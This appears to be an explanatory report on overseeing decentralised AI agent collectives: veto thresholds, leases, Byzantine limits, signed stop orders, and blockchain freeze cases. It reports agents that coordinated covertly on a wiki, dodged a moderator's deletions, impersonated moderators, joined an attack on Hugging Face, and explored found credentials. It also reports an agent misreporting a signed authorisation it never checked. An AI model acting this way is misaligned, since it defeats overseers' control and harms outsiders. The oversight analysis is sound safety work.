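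Whether agents read one another's entries depended largely on when they looked. With the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", agents running GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in only one, because they had looked only at the start, when the store was empty. An agent would likewise miss an overseer's correction that arrived after its last look. Once an entry was visible, agents nearly always read it (in 493 of 501 runs, across all models), but they didn't always believe it. One agent found the value 77 under the label where it had saved its own answer, noted that 77 was incorrect, and submitted its own correct answer, 52.

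Suppose the example collective also has a message board, where its agents post 1,000 of their 100,000 daily messages. The overseers can read half of the board each day, but they would not see the other 99,000 messages. If the colluding agents in failure C post both messages from each of ten pairs on the board, a random half of the board has about a 94% chance of containing at least one complete pair, although the reader still has to notice the connection. A false claim like the one in failure B could reach every agent at once through the board, but the overseers would also know where to post the correction.

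### The wiki episode of May and June 2026

Agents that OpenAI was testing used a few small German-language wikis as a message board in May and June 2026. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions with figures from public statistics websites. Several runs received the same questions at different times, so an agent on the fourth question could post what it had learned for an agent still on the second. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate. Each run lasted an hour or two, and only what was on the wiki pages carried over to later runs.

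Most of the activity took place on DseWiki, a 25-year-old site for software developers. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the site had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents first wrote to it on 24 May, mostly posting lists of links, and began messaging each other in large numbers on 16 June. The published record contains 14,591 saved revisions, a few of them by people.

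A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and took them for spam. Business Today (2026) reports that he spent at least a few minutes every evening deleting pages one by one. On the busiest days he deleted about 100 pages while the agents created about 400. He also restored the front page at least nine times. On 19 June an agent noticed that he was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

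The median page lasted about 15 days, although agents typically stopped writing on a page within about an hour of its first edit. When the main activity ended on 22 June, only 292 of 4,024 pages had been permanently removed, and the clean-up took another five weeks.

In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) found a large drop in activity on pages after the moderator deleted them. This is weak evidence that deletion worked, because agents had usually abandoned a page long before its deletion. The record also contains 62 revisions linked to deleted pages that agents recreated. That is a small number compared with the 5,217 deletions, but many of those deletions came after the agents had left.

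Banning accounts would have done little. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, counted 14,277 different internet addresses behind the 14,591 revisions, and 43% of the names appeared only once. Nearly 99% of the revisions came from address space registered to Microsoft, so the operator could perhaps have blocked that whole range, but this would also have shut out everyone else who used it.

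The moderator could change the store but not the agents, which OpenAI could change. Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and the agents' activity collapsed the next day. The researchers who later uncovered the episode think the collapse probably happened because the company intervened.

Those four researchers, all from outside OpenAI, found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. With the operator's help, they recovered the edits from server logs, including pages that the moderator had deleted, and published them on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). By then, the wiki's owner had ended open editing. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his notice, in which he tells people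 to ask him for a password.

### Reading a record of this kind

Even with all the notes in one place, an overseer can easily misread them. Murtuza's first search for messages between agents used ordinary words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", and found 33 revisions. A later search used the agents' own terms, such as "relay" and "cohort", and found 4,320, so the first search had missed more than 99% of them.

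His first statistical test erred in the other direction. It seemed to show that different agents edited the same pages close together in time more often than expected by chance, but he had accidentally given it only pairs of edits by different agents. The corrected test showed that edits close together came from the same agent more often than expected by chance. Yet the agents were plainly sending each other messages, so a test of timing alone can miss coordination that is obvious from reading the pages.

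A record of edits also leaves out everyone who only reads. Lütje obtained the operator's log of requests to DseWiki. The log contains 7,254 names, of which 2,578 never saved a page or opened an edit form. Of the 1,140 names that took part in the coordination, 1,034 had requested content before they wrote anything. Somebody requested the first coordination page 17 seconds after it was created. Overseers who run a store should therefore log reads as well as writes, though a request does not prove that the text influenced the agent that requested it.

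The notes did not clearly help either. Lütje reconstructed 510 groups of runs whose progress through the questions left a trace, and found no robust link between coordinating and getting further. The traces are incomplete, and few groups demonstrably received an answer in advance, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit.

### Agents that copy what is in view

The wiki stored what each page and the list of recent edits contained at every moment, so researchers can compare what an agent wrote with what it could have seen. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) made this comparison for 1,201 usernames and 5,929 edits in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. They left out usernames that never wrote on a task page, many of which only posted links, but their conclusions were the same when they included them.

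An arriving agent had to choose which page to write on, what to call itself, and how to word its note. In each case, the probability of choosing an option was close to that option's share of what was in view. For example, a page that filled a fifth of the last 100 lines in the list of recent edits received about a fifth of the choices among the visible pages. In the table, a slope of 1 means exact proportion and a slope of 0 means no relation.

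| Choice | What was in view | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Page to write on | Share of the last 100 recent edits | 0.87 |
| Part of a username, such as "Scout" | Share of the last 30 names | 0.83 |
| The same | Share of the 30 names before those | 0.19 |
| Terms coined on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" for round four | Share of earlier uses on the page | 0.94 |
| Typographic habits, such as "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | Share of earlier uses on the page | 0.86 |
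| Near-synonyms, such as "deadline" or "horizon" | Share of earlier uses on the page | 0.79 |

A page's visibility affected whether agents chose it more than its popularity did. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier authors, one with ten recent lines was about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with a single line. Among pages with similar numbers of recent lines, additional earlier authors beyond the first few made little difference. When the page and the list of recent edits pointed to different wordings, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

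De Marzo and colleagues then tried to reproduce the patterns with simple simulations. In the first, each agent creates a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the same page as that edit. About 8.4% of simulated pages attract at least ten agents, compared with 9.7% of real ones. In the second, each newcomer builds a name from three parts, inventing a part 7% of the time and otherwise copying one from the last 30 names. This produces 252 distinct parts, compared with 256 in the record. The researchers chose the 7% partly to match that number, so the overall shape of the distribution is better evidence.

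The third simulation models wording and requires two fitted numbers for each pair of competing forms. It reproduces a pattern in which wording is fairly consistent within each page but differs from one page to the next.

De Marzo and colleagues caution that a username is not exactly an agent, because a run could rename itself and several runs could use one name. They also caution that they know what was visible to an agent but not what it read. Lütje's request log fills only part of that gap. In it, newcomers who used a typical coordination marker had more often requested a page containing one than newcomers who did not (40.2% compared with 31.7%). Lütje first interpreted this as transmission but later withdrew that interpretation, because agents on the same model might behave alike anyway. The same doubt applies to the copying study, because agents on one page often had the same task, and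 similar prompts could produce similar words without copying. This doubt applies least to terms such as "R4", which agents coined on the wiki and which showed the steepest slope.

### The formula for wording

Suppose two forms, A and B, compete for the same job, and A makes up a share s of the uses in view. The chance that an agent writes A is

P = a + (1 − a − b) × s.

Here the floor a is the chance that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and the floor b is the chance that it writes B when it sees only A. The floors reflect the model's own habits. An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" about 5% of the time, and one that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" about 14% of the time.

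If two forms each have a floor of 0.05 and eight of the ten uses on a page are form A, the next agent writes A with probability 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.77. With floors of 0.14, the probability is 0.14 + 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.72. If all ten uses are form A, the probabilities are 0.95 with the 0.05 floors and 0.86 with the 0.14 floors.

The difference looks small for one agent but accumulates as later agents copy earlier ones. If a page starts with ten uses of form A and grows to 100, the expected share of A is still about 90% with the low floors but falls to about 76% with the high ones. The first writer therefore has a lasting influence on newly invented terms, but much less on things the model already has its own way of doing.

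### What an overseer could achieve by writing

De Marzo and colleagues regard this as their most serious result for safety, because anyone who can write to the page that agents read next can steer them without access to the models or their prompts. Overseers could steer agents the same way, for example by putting a correction next to a false claim or starting a convention such as marking every unverified answer.

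Suppose some writers always use one form and everybody else follows the formula. If the overseers want form A, and agents see only recent notes, the share of A eventually settles at the levels below. (On a page that keeps every old note, getting there takes much longer.)

| Who always uses the same form | No floors | Floors of 0.05 | Floors of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers write 2% of notes | 100% | 58% | 53% |
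| Overseers write 10% of notes | 100% | 76% | 64% |
| Overseers write 2%, opponents write 6% | 25% | 38% | 44% |

With no floors and no opponents, even a small persistent group eventually wins over the whole population. But a rival group with three times as many notes limits the overseers to a quarter of it. With higher floors, neither side can move the population far from an even split.

Overseers who can also delete have an advantage over other writers. If a page has two notes in their form and eight in a rival's, the next agent uses their form 23% of the time under the low floors. Deleting six of the rival's notes raises that to 50%. Speed matters because agents respond mostly to recent text. A deletion within the hour could change what the next cohort writes, while one after 15 days mostly removes text from a page that agents have stopped editing.

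An ordinary note would also be hard to keep visible. On 16 June the agents and other visitors made 2,603 edits, so the list of the 100 most recent edits covered about 55 minutes on average. In the busiest hour of the episode, the whole list was replaced in under three minutes. An overseer would have needed nearly 300 edits to fill a tenth of the list throughout 16 June, more than anyone would want to make by hand. The site's operator could instead have put a banner at the top of every page, where other writers could not have pushed it down.

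Agents might see the banner and ignore it. De Marzo and colleagues measured the copying of pages, names and wordings. They only inferred that planted claims and procedures would spread in the same way. The agent that rejected the value 77 is a small counterexample, although it could work out the right answer itself, which agents often can't.

A well-designed agent should be wary of orders it finds on a page. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes agents that build software through a shared board. They must ignore instructions in the content they retrieve, and they check a separate stop switch before every write. The first rule protects them against malicious notes, but it would also make them ignore a genuine notice to stop. Overseers should therefore send stop orders through the switch and use the board for facts that agents can check. A notice also needs a signature that the agents'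 hosts can verify, since agents on the wiki impersonated the site's moderators.

None of these studies tested whether a corrective notice changes what agents do. Researchers could easily adapt Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment to test this by planting a wrong value in the store, adding a signed correction in half of the runs, and comparing the answers.

### Committed minorities and informed members

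In a 2018 experiment with people, Centola and colleagues studied committed minorities, whose members always use one convention, whatever the rest of the group does. They found that such a minority could overturn an established convention once it made up about a quarter of the group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar experiment with language models in 2025. The models formed shared conventions without instructions to do so, and committed minorities could switch them to new ones, as *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) summarises.

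A later paper, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), looks for the exact tipping point. All uncommitted agents start with a memory full of agreement on one word, and the tipping point is the smallest committed share that flips the population to the other word in at least half of 200 runs. The paper tests each pair of words in both directions because a population may prefer one of them from the start, much as a floor favours one form on the wiki.

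*Indirect tipping* (2026) extends such tests to populations of up to 10,000 agents. For one pair of conventions among agents running the model Phi, it calculates which starting conditions lead the whole population to adopt the committed group's convention. The range of these conditions widens as the committed group grows, and at the critical size it includes all of them.

A critical size is hard to reconcile with the wiki, because the proportional rule there implies that each extra note adds a little influence, with no threshold. Memory may explain the difference, since an agent that remembers many successful uses of the old word has a reason to resist, while almost every agent on the wiki was new and knew only what was on the screen. Overseers of long-lived agents should therefore expect notices to achieve little until their number reaches a threshold. Similarly, in the majority model for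 correctors, it took about 220 of the 1,000 agents to dislodge an established falsehood.

Research on animals suggests that the necessary share can be much smaller when most members have no preference. In a 2005 simulation of moving herds and shoals, Couzin and colleagues gave a few individuals a preferred direction, while the rest only stayed close to their neighbours and aligned with them. Larger groups needed a smaller share of these informed individuals to guide them accurately. When two informed subgroups preferred very different directions, the group tended to follow the larger one.

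Robots can act as the informed members of a group. In a 2007 experiment, Halloy and colleagues put small robots that smelled like cockroaches among real cockroaches. The mixed groups chose the lighter of two shelters much more often than groups without robots did.

These results favour overseers only if nobody else is steering the collective, because an attacker can add informed members as easily as an overseer can, and may be able to add more.

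### Finding the board, and the next one

An overseer can't do any of this without knowing where the agents write. The agents had stopped using the wiki two months before outsiders found it, and it was one of many sites. By 9 September, researchers had identified at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). A day later, *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) put the number at more than 20. The counts differ because people count different things, and researchers have not confirmed all the finds.

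The agents' tendency to copy one another helped in the search. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he was sharing new sites within hours. The method works only on pages that search tools can reach, and only while agents keep using recognisable phrases.

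Closing a board may send agents to one that is harder to find. It is unclear from the record whether the deletions on DseWiki had this effect, since agents were already using other sites at the time. A visible board also lets agents object to what others are doing. Lütje cites a controlled experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a trick for cheating on a test spread through a group of agents on a channel that everybody could see. Other agents objected to the cheating on the same channel, and they would have had no chance to do so if the trick had spread through a hidden one.

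In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) passes on a suggestion to give agents an approved board that people also read, and finds it potentially wise. Such a board would suit collectives whose owners want their agents to cooperate. Where agents are supposed to work alone, as in OpenAI's tests, Abrahamsson and colleagues instead recommend giving each agent a separate store and logging what it does there. The message board behind the Hugging Face attack grew out of a package cache that nobody had thought of as a place to talk, so overseers would have to separate and log every store that agents can write to, including those meant only for software.

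## Veto rights spread over many nodes

Somebody needs the power to block an agent that is already doing harm, because correcting what agents read doesn't stop it. A leaderless collective has no single switch that reaches every agent, so overseers can give this power to several veto holders. These are people or nodes allowed to object to an action before or while it takes effect. The veto threshold is the number of objections needed to stop an action.

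### Four forms of veto

Suppose an agent wants to make a payment through a gateway, and ten holders may object.

If the payment needs approval first, the agent sends its request to all ten holders, and those who agree sign it. In a threshold signature scheme, each holder has only a share of a secret key. If the threshold is eight, any eight shares, but no fewer, produce a single valid signature, which the gateway checks before it pays. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes an approval gate in which the holders are themselves AI agents. They work in isolated environments with a read-only copy of the data they need and no credentials for the systems concerned, so a compromised holder can give a bad opinion but can't act on it.

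With a waiting period, the agent announces the payment, and the gateway makes it after a delay, such as an hour, unless enough holders object first. With a freeze, the gateway pays immediately. Holders who later see a problem can sign an order that blocks the account or revokes the agent's credential, and every gateway that receives the order refuses the agent's next request.

With a lease, the holders sign a permission that expires at a set time. The gateway checks the expiry before each payment. The agent's host asks for a renewal before the lease runs out, and holders who object don't renew it.

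| Form | Delay for a good action | If the network splits |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | Until enough holders have answered | Actions stop wherever too few holders are in reach |
| Waiting period | The whole period, every time | Actions go ahead if the objections can't get through |
| Freeze afterwards | None | Agents beyond the split continue indefinitely |
| Lease | None while the lease is valid | Agents beyond the split stop when their leases expire |

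If the connection breaks, an action that needs approval stops, but an action that can go ahead unless someone objects still proceeds. A lease is a compromise that allows action to continue through a short break but not a long one.

If every agent in the example collective has a one-hour lease, the worst case is that the connection breaks just after a renewal. The agent can then go on acting for an hour, plus any error in the gateway's clock and the length of any action already under way. If the clock is a minute slow and actions take up to ten minutes, the limit is 71 minutes. Overseers can calculate this limit in advance, and it is the same whether the agent has crashed or is merely unreachable. At its usual rate, the agent would send about four messages in an hour.

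The signed lease has to state its expiry time. If it ran for an hour from receipt, a host could store a renewal and start it later.

Shorter leases tighten the limit but make outages more disruptive. If the holders renew one-hour leases every 30 minutes, they sign 48,000 a day for 1,000 agents, and every agent can keep running through a half-hour outage. Ten-minute leases renewed every five minutes require 288,000 signatures a day, and an outage of more than ten minutes would stop the whole collective. Software would have to renew the leases, and people would step in only to refuse. A lease also restricts an action only if a gateway or harness checks the lease.

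### How many objections should be enough

If each of n holders objects to an action with probability p, independently of the others, at least v of them object with probability

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from v to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. Suppose that each of ten holders objects to a bad action with probability 0.6 and to a good one with probability 0.02.

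| Objections needed | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 18% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 83% | Under 0.001% |

Requiring three objections instead of one lets through an extra 1.2% of bad actions and an extra 18% of good ones. If one action in 1,000 is bad, the single-objection rule is better only when a bad action does more than about 15,000 times as much damage as wrongly stopping a good one. That may be true of deleting a hospital's records but hardly of ordering office supplies.

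Published designs differ in how many rejections it takes to block an action. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) lets any single veto reject a change to a wireless network, and sends the change to a person if the votes are mixed but contain no veto. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), certain evaluators can each reject an action alone, while the others must reach a set number of rejections to block it. An action that is not rejected either way goes ahead if it gets enough approvals, with riskier actions needing more, and otherwise goes to further review.

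Spreading a veto over many reviewers takes a lot of reading time. If ten people review every action, overseers who can together read 500 items a day can decide on only 50 actions. They could reserve the veto for the 50 most serious actions each day or give most of the reviewer seats to language models.

Absent holders also change the figures. Suppose the network splits and only four of the ten holders can reach the gateway. During a waiting period with a threshold of three, the chance of stopping a bad action falls from 98.8% to 48%. If the gateway instead needed eight approvals, no action, good or bad, would get through.

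### Holders who make the same mistakes

The figures in the table depend on the holders making their mistakes independently. If all ten always err together, they either all object or all stay silent. They then stop 60% of bad actions and 2% of good ones at any threshold from one to ten, which is no better than a single holder.

Even a partial overlap weakens the veto considerably. If all ten holders share a blind spot that covers 10% of bad actions, but judge the rest independently and each still catch 60% overall, then with a threshold of three they stop about 90% of bad actions instead of 98.8%. Adding holders with the same blind spot could never raise this above 90%. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. If a shared failure makes enough copies approve a bad action for it to pass, the chance of a wrong approval is at least the chance of that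 failure, however many copies there are.

Holders who run on language models probably do share blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. To measure how much the models' errors overlapped, Kohli used the formula

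effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced less than 0.1%. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. According to the formula, no number of further models with the same correlation would bring the total above about 2.6 votes.

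Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.79 effective votes, which is a reason to keep some people among the veto holders. Overseers also can't simply put 2.18 into the threshold formula because, as He and Yu point out, two groups can have the same average correlation but very different chances of the rare event in which nearly everybody is wrong at once.

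In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A low veto threshold lets a lone dissenter stop a mistake that a majority vote would have approved, but it also lets a dissenter who is wrong block a correct decision.

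Choosing different kinds of models helps only modestly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. They gave 0.18 fewer per 100 questions on TruthfulQA and 4.3 fewer on Humanity's Last Exam, the largest reduction. On Humanity's Last Exam, they also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered.

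Different models can also fail together because they read the same evidence. In failure B, ten holders who all consult a file containing the false claim will all approve an action based on that claim. At least one holder should therefore check the facts in a different source.

### Capture, and the limits of Byzantine agreement

An attacker can capture a veto in two ways. If blocking an action takes objections from v of n holders, an attacker who captures v holders can halt everything by having them object to every action. An attacker who captures n − v + 1 holders can instead keep them silent, which leaves only v − 1 honest holders, too few to block anything.

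| Objections needed, of 10 holders | Captured holders who can halt everything | Captured holders who can prevent any veto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 |

In principle, a threshold of five or six resists both attacks by up to four captured holders. But if four holders stay silent and the threshold is five, a veto requires five of the six honest holders to recognise the bad action, and the chance of that is 23%. Two captured holders can also do harm when the threshold is three. If they always object, one mistaken objection from an honest holder is enough to stop a good action, so 15% of good actions fail instead of 0.09%.

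This counting assumes one trustworthy gateway that adds up the objections. If many nodes must agree on whether a stop is in force, the limits are stricter. Computer scientists call a node Byzantine if it may do anything, including sending different messages to different nodes. In general, N nodes, B of them Byzantine, can reach agreement only if N is at least 3B + 1.

Suppose ten nodes must choose between "stop" and "resume", and three may be Byzantine. The group can't wait for more than seven signatures, because three might never come. Any two sets of seven share at least four nodes, at least one of which is honest. An honest node won't sign both orders, so they can't both collect seven signatures. With nine nodes, the group could wait for at most six signatures. Two sets of six may share just three nodes, and if those are the Byzantine ones, both orders can pass.

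The shape of the network sets another limit. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) explains that the number of Byzantine nodes must also be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the number of nodes an attacker would have to remove to split it. In the example collective, removing an agent's ten peers isolates that agent, so the connectivity is at most ten. The 3B + 1 rule alone would allow 333 Byzantine agents, but the connectivity rule allows at most four, far fewer than the 20 colluding agents in failure C. The connectivity rule is looser if messages carry signatures that every node can check and forward, because a faulty agent relaying a message can then withhold it but can't alter it.

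Byzantine theory also assumes that every node outside the faulty group judges correctly. He and Yu drop this assumption. They also allow for honest holders who wrongly approve a bad action and honest holders whose support for a good action doesn't arrive in usable form. Suppose that one of ten holders is Byzantine, up to four honest ones may wrongly approve, and up to two may fail to give usable support. The approval threshold must then be at least six, so that five wrong approvals aren't enough, and at most seven, so that good actions can pass. If a shared blind spot could mislead seven honest holders, no threshold would work, because it would have to be at least nine and at most seven.

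### Language models as voters

Although the classical results show that a suitable algorithm exists, a group of language models may not behave like one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers within 50 rounds. Every agent could read all the proposals, and none had a reason to prefer one number to another. Without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16.

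Groups running on Qwen3-14B reached agreement much more often than those on the smaller Qwen3-8B (67.4% compared with 15.8%). Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered agreement on the larger model from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. Real malicious agents reduced it further, mostly by preventing any decision and rarely by getting a wrong number accepted.

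Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on a model with 3 billion parameters, and found that groups often failed even when the number of faulty agents was well within the 3B + 1 limit. They then added a classical filter, ordinary code that removed the highest and lowest few proposals before each agent saw them. Agreement rose to about 100%, and stayed there in ten-run tests in which the filter removed more values than there were faulty agents. The filter succeeded partly because the faulty agents pushed towards the extremes, which it removes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who proposed moderate values could evade it.

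Other researchers have adapted classical methods to agents that answer in ordinary language. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that when agents take turns as leader, several faulty leaders in a row can badly delay a decision. It replaces the leader with evaluators that score every answer, and combines their scores in a way that tolerates a faulty minority. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), agents can't tell trustworthy neighbours from faulty ones by their messages alone, so each agent rates the answers it receives, filters them and then refines its own.

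The first two experiments used small models, and stronger ones may well agree more reliably. Even so, a stop shouldn't depend on a discussion. Each veto holder can judge the action alone, and ordinary code can count the signed objections. Discussions among agents mostly fail by never finishing, so an unfinished vote on a dangerous action should count as a refusal.

### Stop orders that travel by gossip

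Once enough holders have signed a stop order, it has to reach agents that no server connects. The hosts can spread it by gossip:

1. The holders send the order to a few hosts.
2. Each host that receives the order checks the signatures and whether it has seen the order before.
3. If the order is valid and new, the host applies it and sends it to all its peers.

If each step takes one second, an order that starts at one host in the example collective should reach nearly all of the collective within about five seconds, using at most 10,000 messages. The order can overtake the false claim in failure B, which takes hours to spread at each step, as long as the harness forwards the order without waiting for the model.

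Hosts that refuse to forward the order do little harm. Even if a random half of them refused, only about one agent in 1,000 would have all ten of its peers refuse. But colluding owners could surround an agent with hosts that refuse. A host that receives the order can also ignore it, and its peers and the gateways then have to refuse whatever it sends. If they don't receive the order, only a lease will stop the host.

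Stop orders need authentication, because otherwise anybody could halt the whole collective with one message. Hosts therefore need the veto holders' public keys in advance, from a source outside the network those keys are meant to control. The signed text should name the agents or actions it covers and include a serial number. Without the number, an attacker could save an old stop order and send it again, or a host might receive "stop" and "resume" out of sequence and obey the outdated one.

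### The vetoes that agents devised for themselves

The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 developed their own veto system. OpenAI was testing the agents and had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 used a message board and some 700 joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how the agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work. Some agents assigned tasks, but none could force the others to obey.

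Sometimes the system worked well. In one case, an agent that owned a shared file stopped responding, and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write. It looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent had found email credentials and asked the board for consent or a veto before writing to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent apparently complied.

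On other occasions the same conventions gave little protection. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. If ten holders each checked a board every 14.4 minutes on average, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of them checked it within 40 seconds. Another agent found that somebody had changed shared code despite its HOLD. A third found some cloud credentials that no HOLD covered, and took this to mean that it was free to explore what they gave access to.

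Anyone could post on the board under any name, so a name did not prove who had written a message. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. In response, an agent posted a public key and a signed notice that future GO messages would need a signature. Other agents checked this signature, and at least one more created a key for high-stakes GO messages and acknowledgements. Signed messages soon included a plan that asked some agents to hold. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted keys.

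The cryptography was sound, but a valid signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first posted the key under that name, not who that was or whether they had any authority to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, then reported acting "per SIGNED" authorisation. Only 429 (0.7%) of the board's 63,363 meaningful messages were signed. Overseers could avoid these faults by distributing the keys beforehand and having the harness reject unsigned orders before the model sees them.

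The agents' vetoes also mostly protected their shared projects from one another's actions. The vetoed email shows that an agent can use such a system to prevent harm to outsiders, but the same agents continued to attack Hugging Face.

### Freezes of stolen money

Blockchains provide better evidence about stops that people control. A blockchain is a shared ledger maintained by many independent computers, called validators, whose operators have had a lot of practice responding to thefts. Where validators with two-thirds of the voting weight must sign each transaction, those with just over a third can freeze an account by refusing to sign its transactions.

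On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Validators refused to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses, which froze $162 million. The rest had already gone. To recover the frozen money, the network needed a software upgrade that would move it without the thief's signature, and the Sui Foundation organised a vote among the validators. Voting opened on 27 May for up to seven days, but could close after two days if the remaining votes couldn't change a "yes" result. Votes counted in proportion to stake, the amount of currency that a validator holds or that others have entrusted to it, and the Foundation excluded its own stake. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed on 29 May.

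The upgrade allowed exactly two transactions, one for each address. They sent the money to a wallet that requires four of six signatures. Cetus, the Foundation and OtterSec, a security auditor, hold two keys each. Blocking a payment takes three missing signatures, so no single organisation can spend the money or block its use. Critics were more concerned about the precedent. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compares the vote with an earlier decision to reverse a theft on Ethereum, which split that community.

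The blockchain Arbitrum gives emergency powers to a council of 12, nine of whom must sign to use them. After a $292 million theft from Kelp DAO on the weekend of 18–19 April 2026, the council froze 30,766 of the stolen ether, worth about $71 million. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but it must have happened on the evening of 20 April, since The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on 21 April. The council acted with input from law enforcement, according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026). Council member Griff Green described "countless hours of debates" before the freeze (Bitcoinist, 2026).

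To freeze the money, the council gave a core program the ability to impersonate any sender, transferred the funds, and then removed the ability. Members of Arbitrum's forum mostly welcomed the result but pointed out that nine people could do the same to anybody, and that the council had published no criteria for when it would do so. One important safeguard is that only Arbitrum's wider governance process can release the money.

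Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 thefts and failures and examined 52 interventions in detail.

| Who could order the stop | Cases | Typical time to contain the loss | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of key-holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council or committee | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A general vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

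The five votes were mostly about recovering money that somebody else had already frozen, as on Sui, so the last column doesn't show that votes stop thefts better. The times are more informative, and even 30 minutes is slow for software. Some thefts finish within a single block of transactions, before any freeze is possible, so only a check before the action could prevent them.

A quick freeze can also fail. In November 2025 the operators of the Sonic blockchain froze a thief's addresses within two hours, but another address withdrew 78.5% of the money using permissions the thief had signed. An AI agent that has passed its credentials to a helper could evade a freeze in the same way.

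The same month, thieves exploited a flaw in the exchange Balancer. Its team could pause each pool of money, which was in effect a veto, but the designers had made this power expire so that nobody could control the pools forever. It had expired in older pools while they were still at risk, and the theft there succeeded. The team could still pause the newer pools and contained the loss in them.

Validators may also be less independent in a crisis than they look. An interviewee in *The Impact of Blockchain Governance on Network Scaling* (2026) recalls that the foundation behind Terra, a blockchain whose currency collapsed in 2022, normally let validators decide but became much more forceful during the emergency. Most validators agreed to its plan, though some withdrew because they worried about the legal consequences of exercising so much control. This is one person's account, but it suggests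 that a hundred veto holders can all vote the same way when they look to the same organisation for advice.

### Protection, abuse and lost work

Elem and Talmon express the choice between such arrangements as an expected cost:

standing cost + Σ P(h) × (T × D(h) + B).

Here P(h) is the probability of emergency h, D(h) is its damage per minute, T is the time needed to stop it, and B is the disruption the stop causes everyone else. The standing cost is what people lose by having to trust the holders, even if nothing ever goes wrong. For a theft of $100,000 a minute, key-holders who need 30 minutes would limit the loss to $3 million, while a council would limit it to $6–9 million. The faster arrangement is worth having only if the expected saving exceeds the standing cost of the extra trust it requires. Elem and Talmon warn that nobody can measure the standing cost or the disruption with much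 confidence, so the formula is mainly useful for making assumptions explicit.

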